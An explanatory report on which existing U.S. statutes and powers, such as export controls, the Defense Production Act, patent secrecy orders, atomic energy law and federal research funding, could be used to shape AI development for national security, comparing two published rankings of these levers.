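# Existing U.S. legal powers to shape AI research, development and deployment for national security

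## What the levers are and which were expected to be used on AI

The U.S. federal government can influence how companies and universities research, build and release artificial intelligence (AI) without a new law from Congress. It already pays for research, licenses exports, screens foreign investment, issues visas, keeps some inventions secret and can direct industrial production for national defense. Each of these is a legal lever, meaning a power the government holds under a statute, regulation or standing order and could apply to AI work. Most of the levers are older than AI, and several date from the early Cold War, when officials worried about nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union.

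Scholars began listing existing legal powers that could apply to AI once it looked like a national security issue. Their interest grew with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models might help a terrorist group build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and a dedicated federal law could be years away.

### From Congress to a single company

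Many national security statutes (laws passed by Congress) delegate power to the president or a department head, usually with a condition attached, rather than regulating anyone directly. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the president's constitutional powers to issue executive orders* gives an example from immigration law, which lets the president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners after finding that their entry would harm the country's interests.

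An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a delegation from Congress (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). A later president can revoke it, and Congress can cancel the effect of an order that rests on delegated power.

Agencies issue regulations, also called rules. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the 1946 statute on how agencies must act, defines a rule as an agency statement with "future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is an agency's final decision on a particular matter, such as one firm's license application. In practice, a regulation usually binds everyone in a given position and an order binds one company, but the distinction is not always clear. In 2025, for example, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would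 not enforce its AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation on AI-related exports. Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the press release was a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president prioritize, fund and collect information about production for national defense. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, traces the act's typical chain of delegation. Congress gave the president the power to put defense contracts ahead of private ones, and Executive Order 13603 passed that power to six agencies. They use it under regulations administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs most export controls. A company that receives a purchase order marked "DO" or "DX" under these regulations must put it ahead of all unrated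 work. If any official in the chain goes beyond what Congress delegated, the company has an argument in court.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose an export license requirement on a single company at once, without a public rulemaking, by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Nvidia, the chip designer, received one on August 26, 2022, and from that day needed a license to export certain chips to China and Russia.

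### What a power can act on

AI work depends on several quite different things, and a power that reaches one of them may miss the next.

- Chips, the processors that train and run models. They are physical goods, and customs officers can stop them at a border.
- Rented computing, meaning the use of somebody else's chips over a network. The chips themselves never move.
- Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them and enough computing power can run a copy.
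- Access to a running model. The user sends requests and gets answers while the weights stay on the provider's machines.
- Research results, such as papers, code and patent applications.
- People, whose knowledge travels with them.
- Money, whether a federal grant or a foreign investor's stake.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. They cover software and data as well as hardware, but generally not software that its owner has published without restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could therefore control a company's secret model weights in much the same way as a chip, but would have far more trouble controlling them once the company had posted them online for anyone to download.

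### The legal limits

Each lever reaches only as far as the wording of its statute allows. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided in February, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. Six of the nine justices held that a power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax it. Three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, the rule that the executive needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political weight, and saw no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three relied on ordinary statutory interpretation and did not use the doctrine. The dissenters thought the doctrine does not apply to foreign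 affairs or national security. No majority has therefore settled whether it limits security powers. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) followed Justice Gorsuch's version of the doctrine and judged limits on American investment abroad to be highly vulnerable to legal challenge, export controls on civilian technology to be more defensible, and the screening of foreign investors to be the easiest of the three to defend.

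Procedure also limits agencies, which must normally publish a draft regulation, take public comments and delay the rule's effective date. That can take a few months or several years, according to Migala (2024), in *The Lost History of the APA’s Foreign Affairs Exception*, but rules that carry out a "foreign affairs function" can take effect immediately. Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025) declared that this exception covers every federal effort to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across the border. Claussen and Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin’s Attempt to Redefine a ‘Foreign Affairs Function’*, expected courts to reject the claim.

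Export controls hardly need that exception, because Congress gave them their own. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls exempts them, with narrow exceptions, from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking requirements and judicial review provisions. ACUS, a federal body that studies agency procedure, wrote in 1991 that a similar clause in an earlier export statute made licensing decisions final and unreviewable. The Institute for Law & AI presents the is-informed letter as a way to avoid public comment, which an export rule can also do. The letter's main advantage over a rule is that BIS can aim it at one company.

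The Constitution protects speech and fair procedure. Courts presume that a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, is unconstitutional, and in the 1990s they struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. Whether model weights count as speech is unsettled. Due process can require notice and a hearing before the government takes away someone's liberty or property, although Richards notes that procedural challenges to executive orders have not succeeded. Judges also tend to defer more to the president on security matters, and some statutes shield the president's decisions from the courts, including decisions to block a foreign takeover after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS).

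### Two attempts to rank the levers

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., March 2021), by a team at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, ranks ten levers by how likely the government was to use them on AI for national security. It covers only levers that are domestic, formal, direct and grounded in existing law. A domestic lever acts mainly on people and organizations in the United States. This excludes diplomacy and spying but includes visas, export controls and investment screening, because they constrain whom American firms can hire, sell to and raise money from. The restriction to formal levers excludes quiet pressure, and the restriction to direct ones excludes tax incentives and most patent policy. The paper also leaves out wartime and crisis powers.

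They sorted the government's possible motives into three pairs, each combining a benefit to the United States with a related harm to a rival. Officials might want AI for their own defense and intelligence agencies, or want to keep a rival's agencies from using it. The government might want to strengthen the American AI and chip industries, or weaken a rival's. It might also want to know what researchers are working on, and to stop a rival from finding out.

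Fischer and colleagues ranked the levers by judgement and described their inferences as "somewhat subjective". They started with a list from their own earlier research, asked experts for additions, worked from public documents and expert advice, and collected comments on the draft, but they did not search systematically for levers. A lever's rank depended mostly on how easily officials could justify it on security grounds, and the team warned that a crisis would make many of the tools easier to use. Research funding, which was already in use, ranked first. The born secret rule of atomic energy law, which makes certain nuclear information classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, ranked last. Although the review was limited to existing law, for this entry the team had in mind a new AI statute modeled on the nuclear one. They included it to show the full range of what the government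 had done before.

Three years later the Institute for Law & AI asked a narrower question, whether existing law could support a system in which the government tracks and licenses AI hardware and the creation of frontier models, and licenses the models' release. Its short answer was no, because a program that large would almost certainly need new legislation. Its memo also ranked eleven groups of powers by how much they could contribute, with the DPA first. The list deliberately included powers that would probably run into serious trouble in court. The memo gave likelihoods in words to avoid false confidence, and gave no odds on lawsuits because those would depend on how officials used each power.

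| Lever, in the 2021 order | Fischer and colleagues: likelihood of use on AI | Institute for Law & AI: rank and likelihood of use for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Federal research funding | In use; more likely | 4th, as conditions on grants and contracts; reasonably likely |
| 2. Foreign investment restrictions | In use; more likely | 6th; unlikely as a direct tool |
| 3. Export controls | In use; more likely | 2nd; in use on hardware, new uses likely |
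| 4. Visa vetting | In limited use; more plausible | Not ranked |
| 5. Expanded visa pathways | Major reforms unlikely | Not ranked |
| 6. Secrecy orders on patent applications | Perhaps in isolated use; wide use highly unlikely outside a crisis | Not ranked |
| 7. Voluntary screening of papers before publication | Unlikely without much greater security concern | Not ranked |
| 8. Defense Production Act | Unlikely without much greater security concern | 1st; in use, reasonably likely again |
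| 9. Antitrust enforcement | Unlikely for security reasons | 9th; unlikely as a direct tool |
| 10. Born secret rule | Very unlikely without much greater security concern | 7th, as the Atomic Energy Act; somewhat unlikely |

Emergency powers ranked third on the 2024 list, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers ranked fifth. Copyright, the laws against biological and chemical weapons, and the controls on dangerous pathogens ranked lower.

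The two rankings differ partly because they use different criteria. The 2021 ranking is based on how likely each power is to be used for any security purpose, and the 2024 ranking on how useful each would be for one particular system of oversight. Visa policy, for example, can matter a great deal to national security but does nothing to license a model. Emergency powers appear only in the 2024 ranking because the 2021 team excluded crisis authority from the start.

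The DPA rose from eighth to first because the government began using it to collect information from AI developers. Fischer and colleagues had treated the act mainly as a way to increase production, and found it hard to imagine why the government would need that for software. They discussed priority contracts, subsidies and a volunteer reserve of executives, but not section 705, which lets the president collect information from companies. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the DPA to make developers of powerful models report on their training, security and safety tests. The Institute for Law & AI identified section 705 as the main provision behind this requirement. The top-ranked use was already under way by 2024, so the later list was less of a forecast.

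The nuclear entry changed in a similar way. The 2024 memo considered whether the Atomic Energy Act might already cover a model that could work out nuclear weapons data from public information, rather than imagining a "born secret" law for AI. Applying the Act this way would require new regulations but no new statute, so it is a smaller step, though still a doubtful one.

Security concerns about AI had also changed. In 2021, Fischer and colleagues knew of few, if any, AI papers that the government would have wanted to stop, and researchers put new findings online almost at once. By 2024, the worry was what a terrorist or a hostile state could do with finished models.

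Other surveys of existing powers had different aims. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wanted each regulator to govern AI in its own sector and used aviation as a test case. The Center for American Progress' *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* looked for powers to protect consumers, workers and families.

### Four tests for each power

Four tests help assess whether a particular power would work against a particular target, which a ranking cannot show. They are whether the legal text covers the AI object, whether the power is in force, how fast officials can use it, and who can escape or challenge it.

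Whether a legal power covers a given AI item or activity is often the hardest question to settle. Shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export, but IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and the Institute for Law & AI found it uncertain whether that exemption would cover sending model weights abroad.

These powers can also end or go unused. Congress has let four of the DPA's original seven titles expire, and the 2019 renewal of the other three ran only to September 2025. An executive order lasts until a president revokes it. A regulation can remain formally in effect while the agency declines to enforce it, as Commerce did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

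The is-informed letter is one of the fastest levers because it can bind a company immediately. Export rules can be nearly as fast, while ordinary regulations can take years. When Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit under the 2022 export limits, BIS announced a rule against the new versions on October 17, 2023, and it took effect within days.

Companies can avoid the conditions on federal grants and contracts by declining the money, although the Institute for Law & AI suggested closing part of this gap by forbidding contractors to deal with firms that ignore the conditions. Fischer and colleagues pointed out that private AI companies could also sue or move abroad. Del Terzo notes that importers could challenge the tariffs because they paid them directly, but that companies under export controls are reluctant to invite more scrutiny from their regulator, and foreign buyers under CFIUS review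 have a strong incentive to negotiate. Courts may therefore never review a power that has a weak legal basis.

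## 1946 to 1954: secrecy orders, classification and the atomic energy law

During the Second World War, the U.S. government used emergency rules to keep atomic research and some patent applications secret. Congress soon made both kinds of secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, covers nuclear information, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any invention for which someone seeks a patent. Under either law, the government can forbid private people to publish their own work, even if they have never taken government money or signed a secrecy agreement. It generally cannot do that through ordinary classification, which labels information confidential, secret or top secret.

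### How a secrecy order works

An inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it, and publishing that description can help an enemy. In *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, Nestor (2026) traces the first secrecy orders on inventions to the First World War. Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 when a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the orders left over from the Second World War.

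Patent office staff screen applications against the Patent Security Category Review List, which draws on guidance from defense agencies. The public 1971 edition covers chemical warfare agents but also solar generators and inflatable boats. When the government released the 2009 edition, it blacked out almost everything below the main headings. The current list is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it names any AI technique, but Fischer and colleagues expected defense agencies to watch AI applications closely.

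Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the test for a secrecy order depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention. If it does, an agency head need only believe that disclosure "might" harm national security. For a private invention, the Commissioner of Patents shows the application to the defense agencies if disclosure "might" do harm, and must issue the order if one of them concludes that it "would."

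The agencies do not want every dangerous-sounding invention kept secret. Nestor describes an inventor, Farag, who asked for a secrecy order on his method of separating uranium cheaply, for peaceful uses or for bombs. The Defense and Energy Departments refused, and he sued to force them, but in 2007 a federal court found that he had no standing.

An order lasts up to a year, but the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. The act sets no limit on renewals. An order in force during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. The inventor in *Halpern v. United States* applied for a patent in 1945, and officials were still refusing to lift the order in July 1956.

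Orders differ in severity. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the patent office, describes three types:

- The mildest lets the applicant use the technical data widely and file in certain foreign countries, but blocks any disclosure that would amount to an unlawful export.
- Another makes the applicant treat classified data in the application like any other classified material.
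- A general order covers the remaining cases, including orders that agencies outside the Defense Department request.

An applicant can ask the patent office to lift or loosen a secrecy order, but the office passes the request to a defense agency, which decides. The office expects about five requests a year to lift an order and about 20 to modify one or permit some disclosure. The applicant can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks success is unlikely, because applicants may not know why the government chose their invention.

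Anyone who knows of a secrecy order and willfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, under the U.S. Code's *Penalty* provision. The inventor can also lose the patent and every claim against the government based on the invention. Inventors cannot easily avoid the system by applying abroad first, because the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires a license to file a foreign application for an American invention until six months after the U.S. filing.

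### How many orders there are

The Federation of American Scientists (2016), a nonprofit that tracks official secrecy, reports that most secrecy orders cover inventions from government-backed work. Orders on private inventors are known as "John Doe" orders. A total of 5,878 secrecy orders were in force at the end of 2019, and the number has risen every year since. The figures below for 2020 to 2024 are patent office data published in the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Those for 2025 come from two less formal sources, the online essay *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024) and the video *Your patent sucks*, but they add up correctly from the 2024 total.

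| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Lifted | "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The "John Doe" figures must count new orders, not orders in force as Fischer and colleagues thought, because the number fell from 29 to 1 in 2022, when the government lifted only six orders in all. The jump in 2024 came mainly from the Navy and the Air Force, which requested 281 of the 356 new orders. None of them applied to private inventors.

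Nestor puts the average at 15 new private orders a year, or roughly one for every 40,000 patent applications. The published figures do not break orders down by technology, so the public cannot tell whether any cover AI.

### Why private inventors rarely collect

The act gives inventors a right to compensation for the damage an order causes and for any government use of the invention. An inventor can claim from the agency once the patent office says it would grant the patent if not for the order. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. The inventor can also wait to sue until the order ends and the patent issues.

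Both routes are difficult in practice. An inventor has to prove lost income from a product that the order kept off the market. Fischer and colleagues note that government lawyers have often argued that the invention would have earned nothing. While an order is active, the government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. In 1980 a House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

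Secrecy orders can also delay patents for years. Alton Hornback applied for a patent in 1986, came under a secrecy order in 1987 and received his patent only in 2000. When he sought payment for the government's use of his invention after the patent was issued, a court held that the secrecy act did not entitle him to it, according to the law firm Finnegan.

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force in 2014 over the secrecy order on their patent application. They settled for $63,000 in December 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* calls this a rare case of the government paying private inventors for a secret application.

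The couple had also argued that the order violated their freedom of speech. The court refused to consider this because the government had already lifted the order, so the injury was past. According to Nestor, an inventor who obeys a secrecy order until it ends loses standing to challenge it as a speech restriction, while one who sues earlier may face the state secrets privilege. She searched two legal databases and found only two relevant suits that raised the free speech argument, this one and another in which the plaintiff never identified a secrecy order.

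Nestor thinks the act as a whole may well be constitutional, because some inventions are dangerous enough to justify a prior restraint, but that a particular private inventor could have a strong case. In 1971 the government lost the Pentagon Papers case, in which it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the government's own classified history of the Vietnam War. She argues that the government should find it even harder to suppress information that a private person created.

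### The born secret rule

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information whether or not anyone seeks a patent. Its Restricted Data category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information in this category is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment it is created, without an official having to review or stamp it, and stays secret unless the government removes it from the category.

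The 1954 act opened nuclear power to private companies and let the government give them access to some Restricted Data, but it kept the basic rule. People who disclose such data can go to prison if they intend to harm the United States or have reason to believe the disclosure will. The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance. A related provision, the U.S. Code's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports*, requires anyone who invents something useful for producing or using special nuclear material to report it to the government, unless a patent application already describes it.

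The best-known test of the rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, about how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The Energy Department concluded that the article contained Restricted Data, and in March the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block publication.

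The magazine argued that the information was already public and that the act was too vague and too broad to restrain the press. The government answered that the article combined concepts in a form nobody had published. Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical and no statute had authorized the government to seek an injunction against them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorized it to seek one against the article. He also found that publishing the article was likely to cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

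An appeals court heard the case in September but never ruled on the injunction's merits. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur researcher containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* then published the article. The judicial support for the born secret rule is therefore one trial court's preliminary ruling. The episode also showed that an injunction against one publisher quickly becomes useless once somebody else has worked out the same information.

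An AI model could combine public facts into a weapon design, as Morland did. The definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who or what produced the information, so an accurate bomb design would probably qualify as soon as a chatbot generated it. A developer could create Restricted Data by accident while testing whether its model can produce dangerous information about weapons. If a developer trained a model on secret nuclear documents and the model could reproduce them, the government would have a good argument that the weights also contained Restricted Data.

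It is much less clear that the act covers a model that was never trained on such documents but could deduce their contents, because the data may not exist until somebody asks the model the right question. Even if the act did cover such a model, it would let the government address only nuclear risks. A new training method, chip design or model architecture is not data about nuclear weapons merely because weapons designers might use it. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI research itself born secret.

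### Why ordinary classification misses most AI research

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for ordinary classification. An authorized official can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall into a listed category, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. One category covers scientific and technological matters related to national security, which could include AI, but the requirement of government ownership, production or control is harder to meet.

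A method that a company develops with its own staff, money and computers does not meet that condition, however important the method is. Government analysts could write a classified assessment of it, but the classification would cover their assessment, not the company's own notes. This changes when an agency pays for the work under a contract with secrecy terms, because the company is then producing information for the government.

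This matters more for AI than it did for early nuclear research. The government ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb, and kept it secret from the start. Fischer and colleagues point out that companies fund and do most cutting-edge AI research, and that the American chip industry does 96 percent of the country's semiconductor research and development.

### A worked case: a better training method

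Suppose an AI company discovers how to train a model of a given ability with half the usual computing power. A foreign rival with too few advanced chips would badly want the method.

If the company applies for a patent, the government could use the Invention Secrecy Act to keep the invention secret. Patent office staff would have to recognize the application as sensitive, and a defense agency would have to conclude that disclosure would harm national security. The agency might argue that the method would help a rival's military train models despite American export controls on chips. Commercial value alone would not be enough. In 2012 the patent office asked for public comment on whether to hold back applications that threatened economic security, but the act still covers only national security.

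An order would stop the company from publishing the method, and from licensing it or filing for a patent abroad without permission. It would probably not stop the company from using the method to train its own models, because the criminal penalty covers disclosure, not use. It also would not bind a competitor that made the same discovery independently and did not know about the order. Withdrawing the application might not free the company from the order, because under the act the order applies to the invention itself.

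If the company keeps the method as a trade secret, the method never enters the patent system and cannot be put under a secrecy order. It is not nuclear data, and the government neither owns nor controls it. Export law would still matter if the company sent the details abroad. *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991) explains that export controls, not the secrecy act, govern technical data outside patent applications. Fischer and colleagues expected AI researchers' culture of open publishing to make secrecy orders ineffective, but a company that publishes nothing also avoids them. Officials may not mind if the company can keep spies out.

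The company needs no permission under any of these laws to post a paper, and review of papers by security agencies has generally been voluntary. A secrecy order would be pointless after publication. Nestor quotes the director of the National Security Agency, who said in 1979 that an inventor who had chosen to publish in academic journals would have faced "no question of a secrecy order".

The company could even publish first and apply for an American patent later. Inventors have a year to file after disclosing their work, and a patent reform that took effect in 2013 widened this exception, particularly for disclosures abroad. But by publishing first, the company would risk losing patent rights in China and some European countries, where the rules are stricter. Nestor considers the exception a serious weakness in the secrecy act.

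Officials who learned of the paper in advance could ask a court to block it. But they would have no statute like the Atomic Energy Act, whose authority to seek an injunction helped the government in its case against *The Progressive*. Their case would be closer to the Pentagon Papers case, which the government lost.

If the company had instead made the discovery under a classified defense contract, the government could classify the method whether or not the company wanted a patent, and posting the paper could be a crime.

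### Proposals to classify AI research

Some AI safety researchers would like to close these gaps. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a system in which Congress would authorize agencies to classify certain AI research even when it is done outside government. Researchers who published classified findings would face penalties like those for disclosing other classified information. The aim would be to keep dangerous methods from terrorists and rival states, and to slow the development of AI systems that humans might not be able to control. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

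Their main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, but they also point to scientists who kept secrets before the government required it. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists rejected graphite because of faulty measurements and turned to heavy water, but they could never obtain enough of it. Withholding the finding may therefore have slowed the German program considerably.

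The analogy is weaker in other respects. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the basic science behind the bomb was already public and that building one required enormous infrastructure. They note that there are no credible reports of a non-state group having a nuclear weapon, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to secrecy rather than the difficulty of obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium. Frontier AI also needs expensive infrastructure, though a more efficient training method reduces the amount required. That is a reason to keep such a method secret, but it also makes it likely that several companies are looking for one at once.

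Fischer and colleagues expected a born-secret rule for AI to meet resistance from an open, international research community and to be difficult and costly to implement. Mark and Scher also accept that the legal obstacles are large. They think the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research, although courts might give commercial research less protection. A ban on publishing such research would be a classic prior restraint, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Judge Warren applied roughly that standard to an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It would be harder to meet for a general training method, because somebody would first have to use the method to build a model, and that model would then have to cause the harm.

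## From 1958: federal research funding and its conditions

The secrecy laws barely apply to AI research that companies do with their own money. The government has much more say over research it pays for, because a university or company that accepts federal money also accepts its terms. In February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, the Eisenhower administration set up what is now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The agency paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and for much early AI research.

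### Two ways to pay for research

The National Science Foundation (NSF), founded in 1950, mostly gives grants to university researchers and supports only unclassified work. It publishes a call for proposals, and outside experts judge each application on its intellectual merit and its likely benefit to society. According to Fischer and colleagues, NSF managers have little room to overrule the experts. The grantee takes full responsibility for the project after the award, so the NSF's influence comes mostly from its choice of subjects and proposals.

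DARPA's program managers start from a capability they want and look for universities or companies that might build it. They set milestones, review progress and help steer the technical work throughout the project. Much of this work is classified. Most military development money goes through ordinary defense contracts. Under these contracts, the Defense Department specifies what a system must do and companies compete to build it, but officials have less influence over technical choices than a DARPA manager has.

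To find better ways to understand why an AI model gives a particular answer, the NSF could invite proposals and let researchers choose their methods, or DARPA could write a test, fund several teams and drop those that failed it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommended a DARPA-led program on this problem, with the NSF as a partner.

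### What the government gets in return

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies patent inventions they make with federal money. The government keeps a permanent, free license to use each invention for its own purposes. If a university patented a federally funded training method, the military could use it without paying royalties, but the license would not let the military stop the university from licensing the method to others. The act's "march-in" provision also lets an agency make the owner license an invention to someone else, for instance to meet a health or safety need. No agency used this provision in the act's first forty years.

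Patents are of limited use for controlling frontier AI, because companies can keep their methods and model weights as trade secrets. The rules on technical data matter more. Fischer and colleagues explain that in defense contracts, the government's rights to that data depend on who paid for the development.

| Who paid | Government's rights | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Government alone | Unlimited rights | Use the data and disclose it to anyone |
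| Government and company | Government-purpose rights | Use the data and share it for government purposes, including with a rival contractor, but not for commercial ones |
| Company alone | Limited rights | Use and disclose the data only within the government |

If the government paid the full cost of training a model and the contract required the company to deliver the weights, the government could give them to a national laboratory or another contractor. It would have much weaker rights in a model that a company had already trained at its own expense. Agencies also usually accept the seller's standard license when they buy commercial software. Because frontier developers train their main models with private money, the government's stronger rights are more likely to cover a custom version built for an agency than the underlying model.

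### A smaller share of research

The federal government funded 65 percent of American research and development in 1960 and 24 percent in 2016. Fischer and colleagues also describe how the military lost its influence over the chip industry. The military was a key early customer, but by the late 2010s it bought less than 1 percent of chips.

For fiscal year 2020, the White House asked for about $1 billion for nondefense AI research, and Congress provided roughly $150 million more. The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended raising the annual figure to $32 billion by 2026. Actual budgets have stayed far below that. Federal agencies have committed just over $5 billion to the largest current program, the Genesis Mission, spread over more than one year.

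Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $91 billion in capital investments in 2025, mainly in servers and data centers. Capital investment differs from a research budget, and this equipment also runs Alphabet's search engine and cloud business. But training a frontier model depends on this kind of equipment, and the federal research budget includes nothing close to it.

### The AI research law and the chip subsidies

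The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research. It also directed the NSF to fund a network of AI institutes and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The act authorized about $4.8 billion for the NSF's AI work over five years, but Congress still has to provide the money in its annual budget laws. The act gave no agency the power to regulate private AI companies.

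The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered more money on stricter terms. It provided $39 billion to subsidize chip factories in the United States. A company that takes a subsidy must agree not to significantly expand its chipmaking in China or a few other countries of concern for ten years. A 2023 Commerce Department rule generally capped growth at 5 percent of a factory's capacity, or 10 percent for factories that make older kinds of chips. Commerce can demand the entire subsidy back if a company breaks the agreement or knowingly does joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign entities.

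These terms affect AI through its chip suppliers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI chips, accepted them in exchange for a subsidy of up to $6.6 billion, although it has a factory in Nanjing, China. The terms restrict where TSMC can expand, but not which models AI developers train on its chips.

In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, the American chipmaker, in return for subsidies the company was due. These were $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received an option to buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business.

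When the government took shares in Intel, it also gave up some of its earlier contractual protections. It dropped its right to reclaim $2.2 billion it had already paid and its right to a share of certain profits. The CHIPS Act does not expressly mention taking shares in exchange for grants, so the legal basis is open to question, but a company that has agreed to such an exchange is unlikely to sue. In December 2025, Commerce agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup that develops lasers for chipmaking, in exchange for shares.

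### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it and wants to double scientific productivity within a decade by connecting AI models with the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data.

The first $320 million for the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission went largely to national laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects involving 142 universities and 157 companies, and put in more than $250 million, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). In October it announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million and put the first-year total at 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The projects include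 work on fusion reactors, enzymes and rare-earth extraction, so most of the money supports the use of AI in science rather than the development of frontier models.

Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reports that by late November 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission and companies $2.5 billion, much of it as computing and access to models. Both houses of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for the program, which was running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11.

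It is hard to tell how much of the $5 billion is new money. Most of the Energy Department's early Genesis awards came from its regular budget, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, published by IFP, a science policy think tank. The 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. The Defense Department's planned contribution includes more than $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget. Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, has disputed reports that his office is diverting money from other research (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). But the White House's science adviser expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

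Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy re-organization* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia among the corporate collaborators named at the launch. Google has promised $40 million in cloud credits and AI usage. Such contributions give the government access to a company's models but little power over how the company trains or releases them. Federal scientific data may give officials more influence, because AI companies could want the data and the Energy Department can require security measures before sharing it.

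### Who may attach conditions

Presidents have the most freedom when they attach conditions to contracts. The Procurement Act of 1949 lets them set policy for federal purchasing, and courts have generally upheld presidential conditions that have a "reasonably close nexus" to an economical and efficient purchasing system. The Institute for Law & AI calls this test lenient and thinks courts would probably uphold an order to put safety terms into all AI-related contracts.

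Officials would add a standard AI clause to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide purchasing rules, and agencies would insert it into their contracts. One existing clause requires companies that sell refrigerators and air conditioners to track ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI clause could forbid contractors from releasing any sufficiently advanced model until reviewers judge it safe.

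Courts have sometimes been stricter than the Institute's description suggests. In 2022 two federal appeals courts ruled against President Biden's order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, because they doubted that a purchasing law gave him such broad power. The government could more easily defend a security condition on a model it is buying than one on every model the company sells.

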